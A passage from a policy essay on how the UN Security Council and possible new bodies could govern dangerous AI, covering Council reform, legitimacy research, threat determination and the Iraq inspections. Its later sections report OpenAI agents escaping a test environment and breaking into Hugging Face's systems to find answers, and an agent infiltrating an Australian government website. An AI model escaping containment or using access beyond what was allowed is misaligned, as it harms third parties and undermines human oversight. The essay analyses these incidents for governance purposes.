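Pakistan, then an elected member, objected that fifteen states should not legislate for the rest of the world. India, which had no seat, made much the same complaint and added that it would not accept duties from treaties it had never signed. Some international lawyers agreed, arguing that the Charter created the Council to handle particular emergencies and left general law to treaties. Critics also pointed out that resolution 1373 did not define terrorism, which left governments free to use it against their opponents. A law with no end date stays in force until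 the Council repeals it, which any permanent member can prevent.

Defenders replied that Article 39 covers any threat to the peace, including a general one, and that a new treaty would have taken years and might have left out the states that mattered most.

Governments complied quickly on paper. All 191 states then in the UN had sent the terrorism committee at least one report within two years, and about 185 have reported under resolution 1540. Even the objectors passed export control laws, Pakistan within five months of eventually voting for the resolution and India in 2005. Enforcement was much patchier, particularly in poor countries with few trained officials and little reason to think that terrorists or weapons smugglers would use their territory. The political scientist Julia Morse credits much of the later progress on terrorist financing to a blacklist kept by the Financial Action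 Task Force, an intergovernmental body, because banks avoided the countries on it.

A resolution on this pattern could require every state to license large AI training runs, record who buys advanced chips and make it a crime to shelter a system that others are trying to shut down. It would immediately bind the more than one hundred states that belong to none of the prominent AI governance efforts. Uneven enforcement might not matter much for training runs, which need very large data centers. Algeria's foreign minister told the Council in September 2025 that Africa has 1 percent of the world's data storage and processing capacity, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. But running a stolen or escaped system takes far less equipment than training it, so a single state that failed to enforce the rule against sheltering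 could give such a system a place to run.

The United States would probably veto such a resolution, although it is the state best placed to make a general law on AI effective. At the same meeting, its representative said that his government would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. Sierra Leone's foreign minister asked for a global framework because a few countries and private companies held so much power over everyone else. The states most likely to want a general law on AI mostly have no veto.

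### Who has no permanent seat

Africa has 54 UN members and three elected seats on the Council, and Latin America and the Caribbean have 33 members and two elected seats. Neither region has a permanent seat. India, the world's most populous country, has to run for election, as do Germany and Japan. Japan has served twelve terms, the most of any elected member, while more than fifty states have never served.

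African leaders again demanded permanent seats on the Security Council in September 2026. Kenya's president, William Ruto, complained that five nations hold a permanent power over war and peace that the other 188 lack, according to ABC News' *A (permanent) seat at the table of power* (2026). Botswana's president asked that developing countries help set standards for AI, since they supply many of the minerals and energy resources behind it. The Maldives' representative noted in 2025 that small island states make up a fifth of the UN's membership but have no dedicated seat on the Council, the United Nations reported.

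The main proposals differ over whether to add permanent seats and who should get a veto.

| Proposal | Seats | Veto for the new members |
|---|---|---|
| Group of Four (Brazil, Germany, India, Japan) | Six more permanent seats, for themselves and two African states, and four or five more elected ones | Earlier drafts postponed the question for fifteen years |
| African Union | At least two permanent seats and five elected ones for Africa | Yes, for as long as anyone has a veto |
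| Uniting for Consensus (Italy, Pakistan, Mexico, South Korea and eight others) | More elected seats, some with longer terms; no new permanent ones | No |
| Wang | The other G20 members, including the African and European Unions, replace the ten elected members | No, but large majorities could override a single veto |
| Co-chairs of the negotiations | Fixed regional seats | Still open |

Each plan leaves some countries out. Wang would give seats to the states and unions that account for more than 85 percent of the world economy, but would abolish the elections that now allow all other countries to win a seat on the Council. Nigeria and Kenya would share one African Union vote with more than fifty other states, and Pakistan would have no representation.

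Adding vetoes would also make the Council less able to act. In the last section's example, giving vetoes to the six additional permanent members proposed by the Group of Four would reduce the share of real threats acted on from 59 percent to 31 percent. India's ambassador said in October 2026 that new permanent members without a veto would be "second-class" (The New Indian Express, *India says new UNSC permanent members without veto would be ‘second-class’*, 2026). His position is understandable, but distributing vetoes more fairly could produce a council that seldom authorizes action.

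### Why reform has stalled

Under Article 108, an amendment to the UN Charter needs a two-thirds vote of the General Assembly and then ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Any one of the five can therefore block an amendment that would reduce its privileges or give a rival a new seat. Calling a conference to review the whole Charter is easier, because Article 109 requires only the votes of two-thirds of the Assembly and any nine Council members, with no veto. Ryan (2026), in *Reviewing the UN Charter*, called on diplomats to begin preparing such a review. Any amendments the conference proposed would still need the same ratifications.

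The permanent members have given way once, over enlarging the Council from eleven members to fifteen. When the Assembly voted for the amendment in December 1963, France and the Soviet Union voted against it, and Britain and the United States abstained. All five permanent members had ratified it by the end of August 1965. A large majority of the Assembly had made refusal embarrassing, and the new seats carried no veto.

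Today's reformers do not have that kind of majority. Formal negotiations began in 2009, and the Assembly has renewed them every year since, according to the United Nations' *Reform of the Security Council*. The talks gained some momentum in 2024, when governments agreed on guiding principles for reform in the Pact for the Future. The negotiators next aimed to combine the rival plans into a single outline, or "consolidated model", which the United Nations' *Revised Co-Chairs’ Elements Paper* (2025) called a clear objective.

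The following year was less encouraging. African states submitted their own detailed model in April 2026, which the Caribbean states said had filled a critical gap. But a transcript from June (United Nations, *General Assembly*, 2026) shows delegates still arguing over how to describe their disagreements. Japan's ambassador, speaking for the Group of Four, said more than 110 states had explicitly supported adding both permanent and elected seats. That is a majority of the UN, but Article 108 requires 129 votes. Italy's ambassador, speaking for Uniting for Consensus, replied that many states had not yet spoken and that the supporters of permanent seats wanted different things. Some want the seats to belong to regions, while others want them to go to particular countries.

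In July the Assembly passed the talks on to its next session. IANS's *India decries UNSC reform held hostage by small group* (2026) blames Uniting for Consensus, which opposes a negotiating text until there is consensus, although consensus is hard to reach without a text. The article, from an Indian news agency, leaves out the permanent members' part in the delay. In October, China's ambassador warned against hastily adopting a consolidated model, starting negotiations on a text or setting deadlines, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council reform should address over-representation of developed countries* (2026). He also expressed interest in rotating regional seats. The Assembly's new president, Khalilur Rahman, intends to lead the process himself, according to IANS's *UNGA president 'intends to lead' UNSC reform process* (2026), but he has no text to put to a vote.

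Governments that want a more representative body to authorize AI-based defense are unlikely to get one soon by reforming the Council. If they create a new body, they could make it easier to reform by letting a large majority amend its founding treaty, without requiring every privileged member to agree.

### Why approval might matter

States may accept a small body's decisions for several reasons. Scholars disagree about which is most important, and their answers lead to different advice about who should sit on a council for AI.

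Voeten (2005), in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize the Use of Force*, argues that governments and citizens look to the Council for reassurance about a war's consequences, not for an independent judgment of whether the war is right. He had the United States particularly in mind. Other states want to cooperate with it but also to limit its power, and none wants to resist it alone, so they need a shared signal of when it has gone too far. A Council vote can provide this because everyone sees it and knows that everyone else has seen it. Scholars call this account an elite pact because it rests on an understanding among powerful states. On this view, the Council need not be fair or representative, as long as the states able to resist an intervention are part of the bargain.

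In *After Anarchy* (2007), Ian Hurd gives much more weight to belief. He considers an institution legitimate when people think they ought to obey it, apart from any fear of punishment or hope of gain. In his account, states value the Council's approval, and even a temporary seat, because other states respect the Council. In one of his cases, Libya used the Council's own language of law and fair procedure to argue against sanctions, and gradually persuaded other governments that they were no longer justified. If Hurd is right, excluding Africa and India gradually weakens the Council's authority, even while the five permanent members agree.

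Alexander Thompson, in a 2006 article on the first Gulf War, offers a third explanation, based on information. A powerful state that goes to the Council accepts delay, scrutiny and limits on its goals. Because a state with aggressive aims would be less willing to accept these, foreign leaders can infer that a state that does so has limited aims. Foreign publics, who know little about the dispute, can infer from the Council's approval that states with differing interests found the policy acceptable. They would learn much less from the approval of a council of close allies.

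Hurd, Thompson and Voeten would disagree about whether India should have a permanent seat. Hurd's argument supports a seat because many people think India's exclusion is unfair. Thompson's supports one if India's interests differ enough from those of the present members to make the Council's approval more informative. Voeten's supports one only if India could help resist a state that exceeded the agreed limits.

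### What polls and experiments have found

Presidents often gain popularity at the start of a military crisis. In a 2004 study of American uses of force between 1945 and 2001, Terrence Chapman and Dan Reiter found that this gain was up to nine percentage points larger when the Council supported the action. Support from regional organizations had no significant effect. But the Council rarely backed American military action in those years, so the result depends on a few unusual cases. Presidents may also have sought approval mainly for wars that were popular anyway.

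Survey experiments avoid this problem by randomly varying what people are told about the same imaginary war. In a study published in 2011, Joseph Grieco and colleagues did this by telephone with a national sample of Americans. Joint endorsement by the Council and NATO raised support in that study by 24 to 27 points, according to *Social Cues* (Chu 2025). The study varied both endorsements together, so its result doesn't isolate the Council's effect. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz found that the Council's endorsement made Americans more supportive of war.

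Chu separated the two by having respondents read a news article about armed groups killing thousands of civilians in a foreign country. The article included whether NATO and the Council supported American intervention. He ran versions of the experiment in three countries.

| People surveyed | Comparison | Change in support, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Americans | NATO alone endorses, compared with neither | +26.4 |
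| 1,000 Americans | Council endorses as well as NATO, compared with NATO alone | +4.3 (could be chance) |
| 408 Americans | Average effect of NATO | +15.7 |
| 408 Americans | Average effect of the Council | +6 |
| 7,852 Japanese | NATO alone endorses, compared with neither | about +16 |
| 7,852 Japanese | Council alone endorses, compared with neither | about +7 |
| 1,839 Egyptians | Average effect of the Arab League | almost +6 |
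| 1,839 Egyptians | Average effect of NATO or the Council | No significant change |

Chu concludes that people mostly respond to the views of countries they see as part of their own group. Americans and Japanese look to fellow democracies, whose views NATO represents, and Egyptians look to other Arab states. The historical polls fit this reasonably well. American support was 57 percent for intervention in Bosnia, which both NATO and the Council approved, and 53 percent for intervention in Kosovo, which the Council did not authorize. But only 34 percent supported intervention in Haiti in 1994 despite the Council's approval, so other factors clearly matter too.

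These results weaken the claim that people trust the Council because it is neutral. Japanese respondents saw it as more independent and harder to persuade than NATO, but those who held this view most strongly were not noticeably more influenced by its approval. Law also seems to have a limited effect. In another American experiment, Chu told some respondents that intervention would be illegal without the Council's authorization. This reduced support when NATO also opposed the war, but made little difference when NATO supported it.

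Chu found that the Council's approval moved Japanese opinion by only two or three points, even among people who distrusted American military judgment. This counts against the idea that approval reassures the public. It weakens Voeten's account less than it may seem, because that account also concerns how governments coordinate, and a survey of citizens cannot show whether approval would lead China to tolerate a strike that it would otherwise resist.

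Evidence about officials is thin. *Multilateralism and the Use of Force* (Busby, Kafura and colleagues, 2020) noted that earlier research had paid little attention to people who make or shape foreign policy. Chu asked 103 British members of parliament which kind of humanitarian intervention they would be more likely to support. Forty-seven percent chose one approved by NATO but not the Council, and 21 percent chose one approved by the Council but not NATO. Governments' actions may be better evidence. Countries other than the United States paid for most of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Council had authorized. In 2003, when the United States was preparing to invade Iraq without a clear authorization, Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops attack from Turkish soil. But the two wars differed in many other ways, most obviously because Iraq had just annexed a neighbor before the first.

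An experiment by Atsushi Tago and Maki Ikeda suggests that asking for the Council's approval can increase public support for military action even when the request is vetoed. Japanese respondents supported American military action about equally whether the Council approved it unanimously, approved it over some dissent, or failed to approve it because Russia and China vetoed it. Support was lower only when the United States expected opposition and never asked. Tago and Ikeda think governments get credit for trying, while Chu thinks respondents discounted Russia and China and noticed that friendly democracies had agreed.

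These findings suggest that a coalition of democracies could win its own citizens' support for AI-based defensive action without the Council, but they don't show that it could win support elsewhere. The studies did not survey people in China, India or Russia, and the Egyptian results give little reason to expect NATO's approval to impress them. A new AI council would start with no public standing, so endorsements from bodies that people already identify with, such as the African Union or the Arab League, might add more support than the council's own vote.

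Wider membership could also help a body's legitimacy. Clark, Mikulaschek and Morse (2024) argue in *A Seat at the Table* that citizens view the UN more favorably after their country joins the Council, partly because people may prefer organizations in which their country has influence. This gives a new body a reason to rotate its seats, even if rotating members have little power to change a decision.

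### Three kinds of consent

Public support in the countries carrying out an operation is different from the consent of those subject to it. An operation against a dangerous AI system could have the consent of the states that decide on it, the state where it takes place, and the people who live with the consequences.

The Council is designed to secure the consent of the states that make the decision. The target state's consent is much weaker, because it rests only on its promise in Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions. Governments made that promise in general terms, often decades ago, and few can have imagined a foreign AI system entering a domestic data center. A state's consent would be far more meaningful under a treaty that described the permitted measures and allowed the state to leave after giving notice. The Council can act without new consent from the target state, as when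 it authorized force in Libya in 2011. It can also act at a government's request, as when it authorized the Kenyan-led police mission to Haiti in 2023.

Haiti also shows that a government's consent is not the same as its people's. Ariel Henry, the prime minister who asked for the mission, had come to office without an election. The Council has no procedure for asking the people affected and relies on governments to speak for them. With AI, those people may live almost anywhere. Shutting down a large data center could disrupt hospitals and banks in countries that were neither the target nor members of the Council. If an AI system could kill everyone, doing nothing would affect everyone too, so requiring every affected person's agreement would rule out both acting and not acting.

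A more realistic substitute is to give people a way to challenge what was done to them. In 2001 the Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people whose assets every state had to freeze, without giving him a hearing. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2008 that the European Union could not freeze his assets without giving him a chance to answer the evidence. The Council responded the following year by creating an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the list. Owners and users of a data center could have a similar right to see the evidence afterward and to claim compensation if the alarm was false.

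AI may make such challenges harder to bring. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines what would happen if a superintelligent system held public authority. He draws on a theory in which people are free only if they can effectively contest the power that others hold over them, even when those others are kind. People need to understand a decision to contest it, correct mistakes in it or hold the decision-maker accountable. Rost therefore argues that these safeguards start to fail together when a system's reasoning is far beyond what the people it governs can understand.

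Bounded AI services that carry out a human decision are a milder case. But if an AI system identified the threat, recommended the response and carried it out, Council members might approve something that none of them could explain to the people affected, which would also make their consent worth less.

### Companies that run the systems

The companies that build the most capable AI have no seat or vote on the Council, though it can invite them to speak, as it did in September 2026. Its resolutions bind them only through the laws of states. An operation might still depend on these companies, because a developer's engineers may be the only people who know how to adapt its defensive system to a new threat or shut down a copy that has escaped. A government could order the company to help, but it might find it hard to tell whether the engineers were doing their best.

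The UN Charter contains a partial precedent for including suppliers in decisions. Under Article 44, before the Council asks a state without a Council seat for troops that the state has promised, it must invite that state to take part in decisions about how to use them. The rule has never applied, because no state ever promised troops under Article 43. A new body could adapt it by letting a company that supplies a defensive AI service advise on how to use the service and refuse uses the company considers unsafe.

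Going further and giving companies a vote on the target would be unwise, because the supplier may well compete with the developer under suspicion and would profit if the body shut its rival down. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund's argument that knowing better than others does not by itself give anyone the right to rule them. Engineers can be indispensable in explaining what a system might do, but that does not give them the authority to decide whether to destroy it. Companies have no seat on the Council, but their interests are already partly represented there, since the leading American and Chinese developers each have a home government with a veto.

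### Secret and very fast action

The research on legitimacy concerns military operations that governments argued for in public and that took weeks or years. An AI-based defensive action might be over in minutes, or governments might keep it secret so that the target could not prepare. In either case, the public could not react to an endorsement until after the action.

Secrecy removes most of what Voeten and Thompson think makes Council approval useful. Other governments cannot treat a vote as a shared limit if they do not know it took place, and they may be unable to tell whether a hidden intrusion into a foreign network stayed within the approved terms. A state that avoids public scrutiny also loses the chance to show that its aims are limited. If the operation later came to light, the closest match in the experiments would probably be the American action that never went to the Council,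 the version Japanese respondents liked least. But those respondents were judging an open military operation, and people might feel differently about a cyberattack that killed nobody.

It is easier to act quickly in an emergency if states have already debated and approved the rules in public, as they could for Drexler's AI services. Courts work similarly when they issue a search warrant in secret under a published law and let the suspect challenge it later. Public rules would let other states watch for breaches, and the sponsors could face scrutiny in advance.

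None of the experiments described here tested this arrangement. Respondents judged one intervention in one crisis, and they might support it less if they knew only that governments had approved a general rule years earlier. Support for such a rule could also fall sharply after the first false alarm, especially in countries that had no vote on the rule.

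## Establishing that a threat exists, and in time

Even if governments had approved the rules for AI-based defense in advance, someone would still have to establish that a particular system was dangerous. The Security Council's equivalent is the threat determination under Article 39 of the UN Charter, without which it can neither impose sanctions nor authorize force. The Charter doesn't define a threat to the peace or set a standard of evidence for finding one. If no permanent member vetoes the finding, nine members can make it based on an inspector's report, one government's intelligence or television coverage.

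### Who can raise the alarm

Any UN member can bring a dangerous situation to the Council under Article 35, and the Council's president must call a meeting if any of its fifteen members asks for one. The General Assembly can also draw the Council's attention to a danger, and so can the Secretary-General under Article 99. Secretaries-General have rarely invoked that article, though Dag Hammarskjöld did so over the Congo in 1960 and António Guterres over Gaza in December 2023.

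Companies and scientists cannot bring a matter to the Council themselves. An engineer who believed that her employer had lost control of an AI system would have to persuade a government or the Secretary-General to raise the matter. The Council may investigate under Article 34, but it has no intelligence service, so it mostly depends on what governments, UN officials and specialized agencies choose or are able to tell it.

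### How "threat to the peace" grew

The Charter's founders were thinking mainly of invading armies, and the Council at first read Article 39 narrowly. In 1946 Poland wanted the Council to treat Franco's government in Spain as a threat to the peace. A subcommittee concluded that Spain was a potential menace but not yet a threat under Article 39. A government worried about a foreign training run would face much the same objection, since the harm would still lie in the future.

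Later Councils have been far less strict.

| Resolution | What the Council found to be a threat to the peace |
|---|---|
| 232 (1966) | The situation in Southern Rhodesia, where a white minority had seized power |
| 748 (1992) | Libya's failure to renounce terrorism and answer requests over the Lockerbie bombing |
| 794 (1992) | The scale of human suffering in Somalia's civil war |
| 1368 (2001) | Any act of international terrorism |
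| 1540 (2004) | The spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons |
| 2177 (2014) | The extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa |

The Ebola resolution is the closest precedent for an AI accident, because no one caused the threat deliberately. More than 130 states sponsored it and the Council adopted it unanimously. Members agreed easily partly because the resolution required little of them. It did not invoke Chapter VII, and it mainly urged governments to send help and lift travel bans. It also came almost six months after doctors had identified the outbreak. In 2020 the Council took nearly four months after the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic to adopt a resolution on Covid-19, largely because the United States and China disagreed about mentioning the WHO. That resolution called the pandemic only "likely to endanger" peace, a weaker finding than a threat to peace.

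In 1995, the appeals chamber of the UN's tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a threat to the peace is more of a political concept than a legal one, although the Security Council must stay within the UN's purposes. The Council would therefore face few legal obstacles if its members wanted to find that an escaped AI system threatened the peace.

But a loose standard makes mistakes easy. On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. That day, at the Spanish government's request, the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1530, which condemned the attack as the work of the Basque separatist group ETA. Islamist militants had planted the bombs, as Spanish police began to discover within days. The resolution did little damage because it ordered no action against anyone in particular. A similar mistake about the source of an AI attack could do much more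 harm if the Council authorized a response based on it.

### Inspectors who refer cases to the Council

Governments have assigned fact-finding on nuclear and chemical weapons to separate agencies. Most states without nuclear weapons have to declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors check the declarations by measuring the material, sealing containers, installing cameras and taking samples that can reveal undeclared work. If the figures don't match, the agency's director general reports to a board of 35 governments. If the board finds by majority vote that the state has broken its obligations, it reports the case to the Council, which decides what to do.

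Establishing that a threat exists can take years. An Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant in August 2002. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach in September 2005 and reported it to the Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions that December. Inspectors took almost four years to conclude that a building Israel had bombed in Syria in 2007 was very likely a nuclear reactor. The board referred Syria to the Council in June 2011, which took no action.

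The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a faster procedure on paper. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member executive council vote within twelve hours to stop it. In grave and urgent cases, the executive council can take its findings directly to the Security Council. No member has demanded such an inspection, probably because a mistaken accuser would be embarrassed and could expect a demand in return.

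An AI agency could copy this division of labor, but its inspectors would have a harder job. Uranium can be weighed and chemical weapons leave residues, but anyone with access to an AI model can copy it in a few hours without leaving a trace at the original site. Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity use, which would help them find large training runs but not stolen copies. They would also need the right to enter the countries that matter most. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes only the five permanent members as nuclear powers, and they choose which of their sites the IAEA may inspect. The United States and China might well insist on the same privilege for their AI laboratories.

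### Iraq, 2002 to 2003

The Council had inspectors in Iraq but could not agree on what their findings meant. After the 1991 Gulf War, it had ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UN inspectors destroyed a great deal, but left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years. In September 2002, President George W. Bush warned the General Assembly that action would be unavoidable if Iraq did not comply.

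On 8 November 2002 all fifteen Council members, including Syria, voted for resolution 1441. They decided that Iraq was already in "material breach" of its obligations and offered it "a final opportunity" to comply. Iraq had thirty days to give a full account of its weapons programs, and had to let inspectors into any site without delay. False statements combined with a failure to cooperate would be a further breach. The inspectors were to report any obstruction, and the Council would then meet immediately to consider the situation. The Council also recalled its earlier warnings of "serious consequences."

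All the members could vote for this text because it left open who would decide on war. The American ambassador, John Negroponte, assured the Council that the resolution contained no hidden trigger, but added that it did not stop any state from enforcing earlier resolutions. China, France and Russia said in a joint statement that the resolution ruled out any automatic use of force.

Inspections resumed on 27 November. Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat, led the search for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, led the nuclear inspections. Iraq handed over a declaration of about 12,000 pages, much of it old material. By mid-March, Blix's teams had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. They found no stockpiles, but they did find some empty chemical warheads and a type of missile that flew farther than the permitted 150 kilometers. Iraq began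 destroying the missiles on 1 March.

But Iraq could not show what had happened to many of its old weapons, including around 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. In January Blix complained that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament. In February he warned the Council against assuming that weapons existed just because nobody could account for them.

On 5 February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, spent more than an hour presenting his government's evidence to the Council. He showed satellite photographs, played intercepted conversations and described what informants had told American and allied intelligence services. He argued that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons, was buying aluminum tubes to enrich uranium and had ties to al-Qaeda.

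The inspectors could check part of this. Blix replied nine days later that truck movements in one set of photographs might have been routine. On 7 March ElBaradei reported that the tubes were probably meant for rockets. He also reported that documents about Iraqi attempts to buy uranium from Niger, which other American officials had relied on, were not authentic. Nobody at the UN could check the main source for the claim about mobile laboratories, an Iraqi defector in Germany codenamed Curveball. American intelligence officers had not questioned him, and he later admitted that he had made the story up.

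Britain, Spain and the United States had meanwhile proposed a second resolution declaring that Iraq had missed its final opportunity. They later added a deadline of 17 March. Only Bulgaria was sure to join them, which left them five votes short. Six elected members (Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan) would not commit, and the French president, Jacques Chirac, announced that France would vote no whatever the circumstances. On 17 March the sponsors abandoned the resolution without a vote. The inspectors left the next day, and the invasion began on 20 March. The American and British governments argued that Iraq's breaches had revived the Council's 1990 authorization of force. Many international lawyers rejected this argument, and Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, later called the war illegal.

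An American-led team searched Iraq for more than a year after the 2003 invasion. It found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991. In 2005 a US presidential commission said the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons.

The members who wanted more inspections were right, although few of them were confident that Iraq had disarmed. Chirac thought in February that Iraq probably still had some illegal weapons. The members mainly disagreed about how much doubt the Council could accept, and for how long. Blix asked for months to continue inspections, but the United States had an army waiting in Kuwait and did not want to keep it there through the summer.

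Resolution 1441 also put the burden on Iraq to prove that it no longer had banned weapons. A government accused of keeping a dangerous AI model would have a harder time proving its case, because it could let inspectors search every data center in the country and still not prove that no copy remained on a computer somewhere else.

### The Council's meetings on AI

Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to the *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) from Security Council Report, a research organization that follows the Council's work. Between the two, Albania and the United Arab Emirates arranged an informal meeting that dealt partly with hate speech. ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reports that at the first meeting, China warned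 against letting AI become a "runaway horse" and the United States warned against governments using it for censorship or repression. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, was due to chair an open debate in September 2025, with Yoshua Bengio among the briefers (Security Council Report, *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

On 2 September 2026, members also held an informal dialogue about using AI to prevent and resolve conflicts. On 11 September they met to mark 25 years since the attacks on the United States, and the agenda included militants' use of AI and drones, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

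The meeting of 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the possibility that people lose control of it. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France brought the subject to the Council because AI makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons easier to get. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, gave a more direct reason in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). He wrote that incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer showed that models could act outside the limits their designers had set, and that they were a real threat when they did. He added that it would be naive to think governments had heard about every incident.

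Britain's position was closest to France's. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that British foreign secretary Ed Miliband told the Council it could not leave preventing disaster to the companies, and promised to seek a single set of global safety standards when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that worries about control did not justify constraining AI with a new global governance structure.

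China's position was more mixed. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, attacked countries that form technological cliques or seek "digital hegemony", and promoted open-source models. But China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, as The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) points out. China might therefore vote for shared reporting or inspections, though it is unclear how it would vote if the inspectors wanted to enter a Chinese laboratory.

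Russia mostly objected to discussing AI in the Security Council. Its deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, argued that Western states dominate the Council and would use it to protect their lead in AI, according to *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. He wanted governments to discuss AI-assisted cyberattacks in the UN's body on information security, and autonomous weapons in the expert group in Geneva. He accepted that AI carries risks and that people should be able to intervene and switch systems off, but thought each state should decide how.

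French foreign minister Barrot was the only foreign minister of a permanent member who had publicly called the summer's incidents a threat, and even he did not propose a finding under Article 39. The Center on International Cooperation concluded that AI's place under that article is undeveloped and that it is hard to attribute responsibility for AI-related harm through the UN's existing mechanisms.

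Identifying an attacker is probably harder than agreeing that a threat exists. Council members have already stretched the term "threat to the peace" in Article 39 to cover the 2014 Ebola outbreak, and they could stretch it to cover software as soon as they wanted to. But they cannot establish who launched an attack by voting on it. In Resolution 1530, the Council blamed the Basque group ETA for the 2004 Madrid train bombings, which jihadists had carried out.

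### The Hugging Face incident

The incident that prompted France's meeting suggests how the Council's procedure would work on a real case. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems escaped from their test environment. To look for the answers, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a Franco-American company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions over five days, or roughly one every 25 seconds.

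The attack ran from 9 to 13 July, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). No government is known to have been aware of it during those five days. Hugging Face detected and dealt with the intrusion that week, reported it to law enforcement and told the public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company had a log of more than 17,000 events and was confident that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, but did not know which model had powered them.

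OpenAI did not know either. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams had seen an agent communicating without permission and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July had not understood how serious this was. A security alert on 19 July led the company to investigate. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and only then realized that the two companies were dealing with the same incident. OpenAI told the public the next day.

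Hugging Face could not have taken the matter to the Council. The American government could have, but it had little reason to invite the Council to examine an American company. France was a more likely sponsor because it had a permanent seat and a connection to the victim. No member can veto adding an item to the agenda, so France could probably have obtained a meeting within a day or two of the disclosure on 16 July. The Secretary-General could also have raised the matter under Article 99.

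At a meeting on 17 July, France could have proved very little. Hugging Face's log showed what the agents had done on the company's machines, but not who had sent them or why. Some delegates would have suspected a foreign intelligence service or a criminal gang. If the Council had named a culprit that day, it might well have repeated its mistake over Madrid.

By 21 July the source of the attack was certain, but only because OpenAI had admitted it. The motive became clear over the following weeks. A Hugging Face employee who helped to reconstruct the attack concluded that the agent had not been trying to break things, which supported OpenAI's account. On 26 August OpenAI published a full technical report, and METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). None of this evidence would have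 been available if OpenAI had stayed silent, whether by choice or on its government's orders.

The Council would have had trouble acting on the evidence even if it had all of it. A company's accident is not an act of its government unless the government directed or controlled it, so France could not have accused the United States of an attack. Article 39 does not require a guilty state, so the Council could still have found a threat to the peace, as it did with Ebola. But as far as anyone could tell, the agents had destroyed nothing important, so most members would have thought the finding excessive. The United States could have vetoed it in any case.

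A second incident suggests that outsiders may often learn of such events long after they happen. Reuters reported that on 23 September, while the Council was meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a government website in June. His government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a November 2026 article in Information Age.

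### Days from event to decision

The Council can act quickly. The table counts days from the start of each event.

| Event | First Council resolution | Resolution permitting force |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea invades South Korea, 25 June 1950 | Same day | 2 days |
| Iraq invades Kuwait, 2 August 1990 | Same day | 119 days |
| Attacks on the United States, 11 September 2001 | 1 day | None, though the Council recognized the right of self-defense |
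| Protests begin in Libya, 15 February 2011 | 11 days | 30 days |
| AI agents attack Hugging Face, 9 July 2026 | None; first meeting on AI safety after 76 days | None |

The Hugging Face comparison is partly unfair because nobody died and nobody was asking for troops. The 76 days therefore reflect a lack of urgency as well as slow procedure. If the agents had shut down a country's hospitals, the Council would surely have met much sooner.

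The fast decisions all followed events that nobody could miss. In Korea the Council also had help from observers whom the UN had sent there before the war. Two Australian officers had just toured the border, and reported that South Korea's army had positioned itself for defense. That made it much harder for North Korea to persuade anyone that the South had attacked first. (The Soviet Union, which might have vetoed the resolutions, was boycotting the Council.)

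In the Hugging Face attack, the slow part was finding out what had happened. Eleven days passed between the start of the attack and OpenAI recognizing the agents as its own. A council that could vote within an hour would not have helped during that time, because its members would not have known whom to give orders to. Even if they had known everything from the start and acted as fast as the Security Council did after September 11, the agents would have taken about 3,500 actions before the vote, so the fastest threats would need approval in advance.

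### What better monitoring could do

AI can help people discover attacks sooner. Hugging Face's own AI tools flagged the intrusion, and its analysts used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of the usual days. Similar tools could search many companies' records for signs of the same attacker. If Hugging Face and OpenAI had both been sending incident reports to a shared center, someone there might have connected the reports before 20 July.

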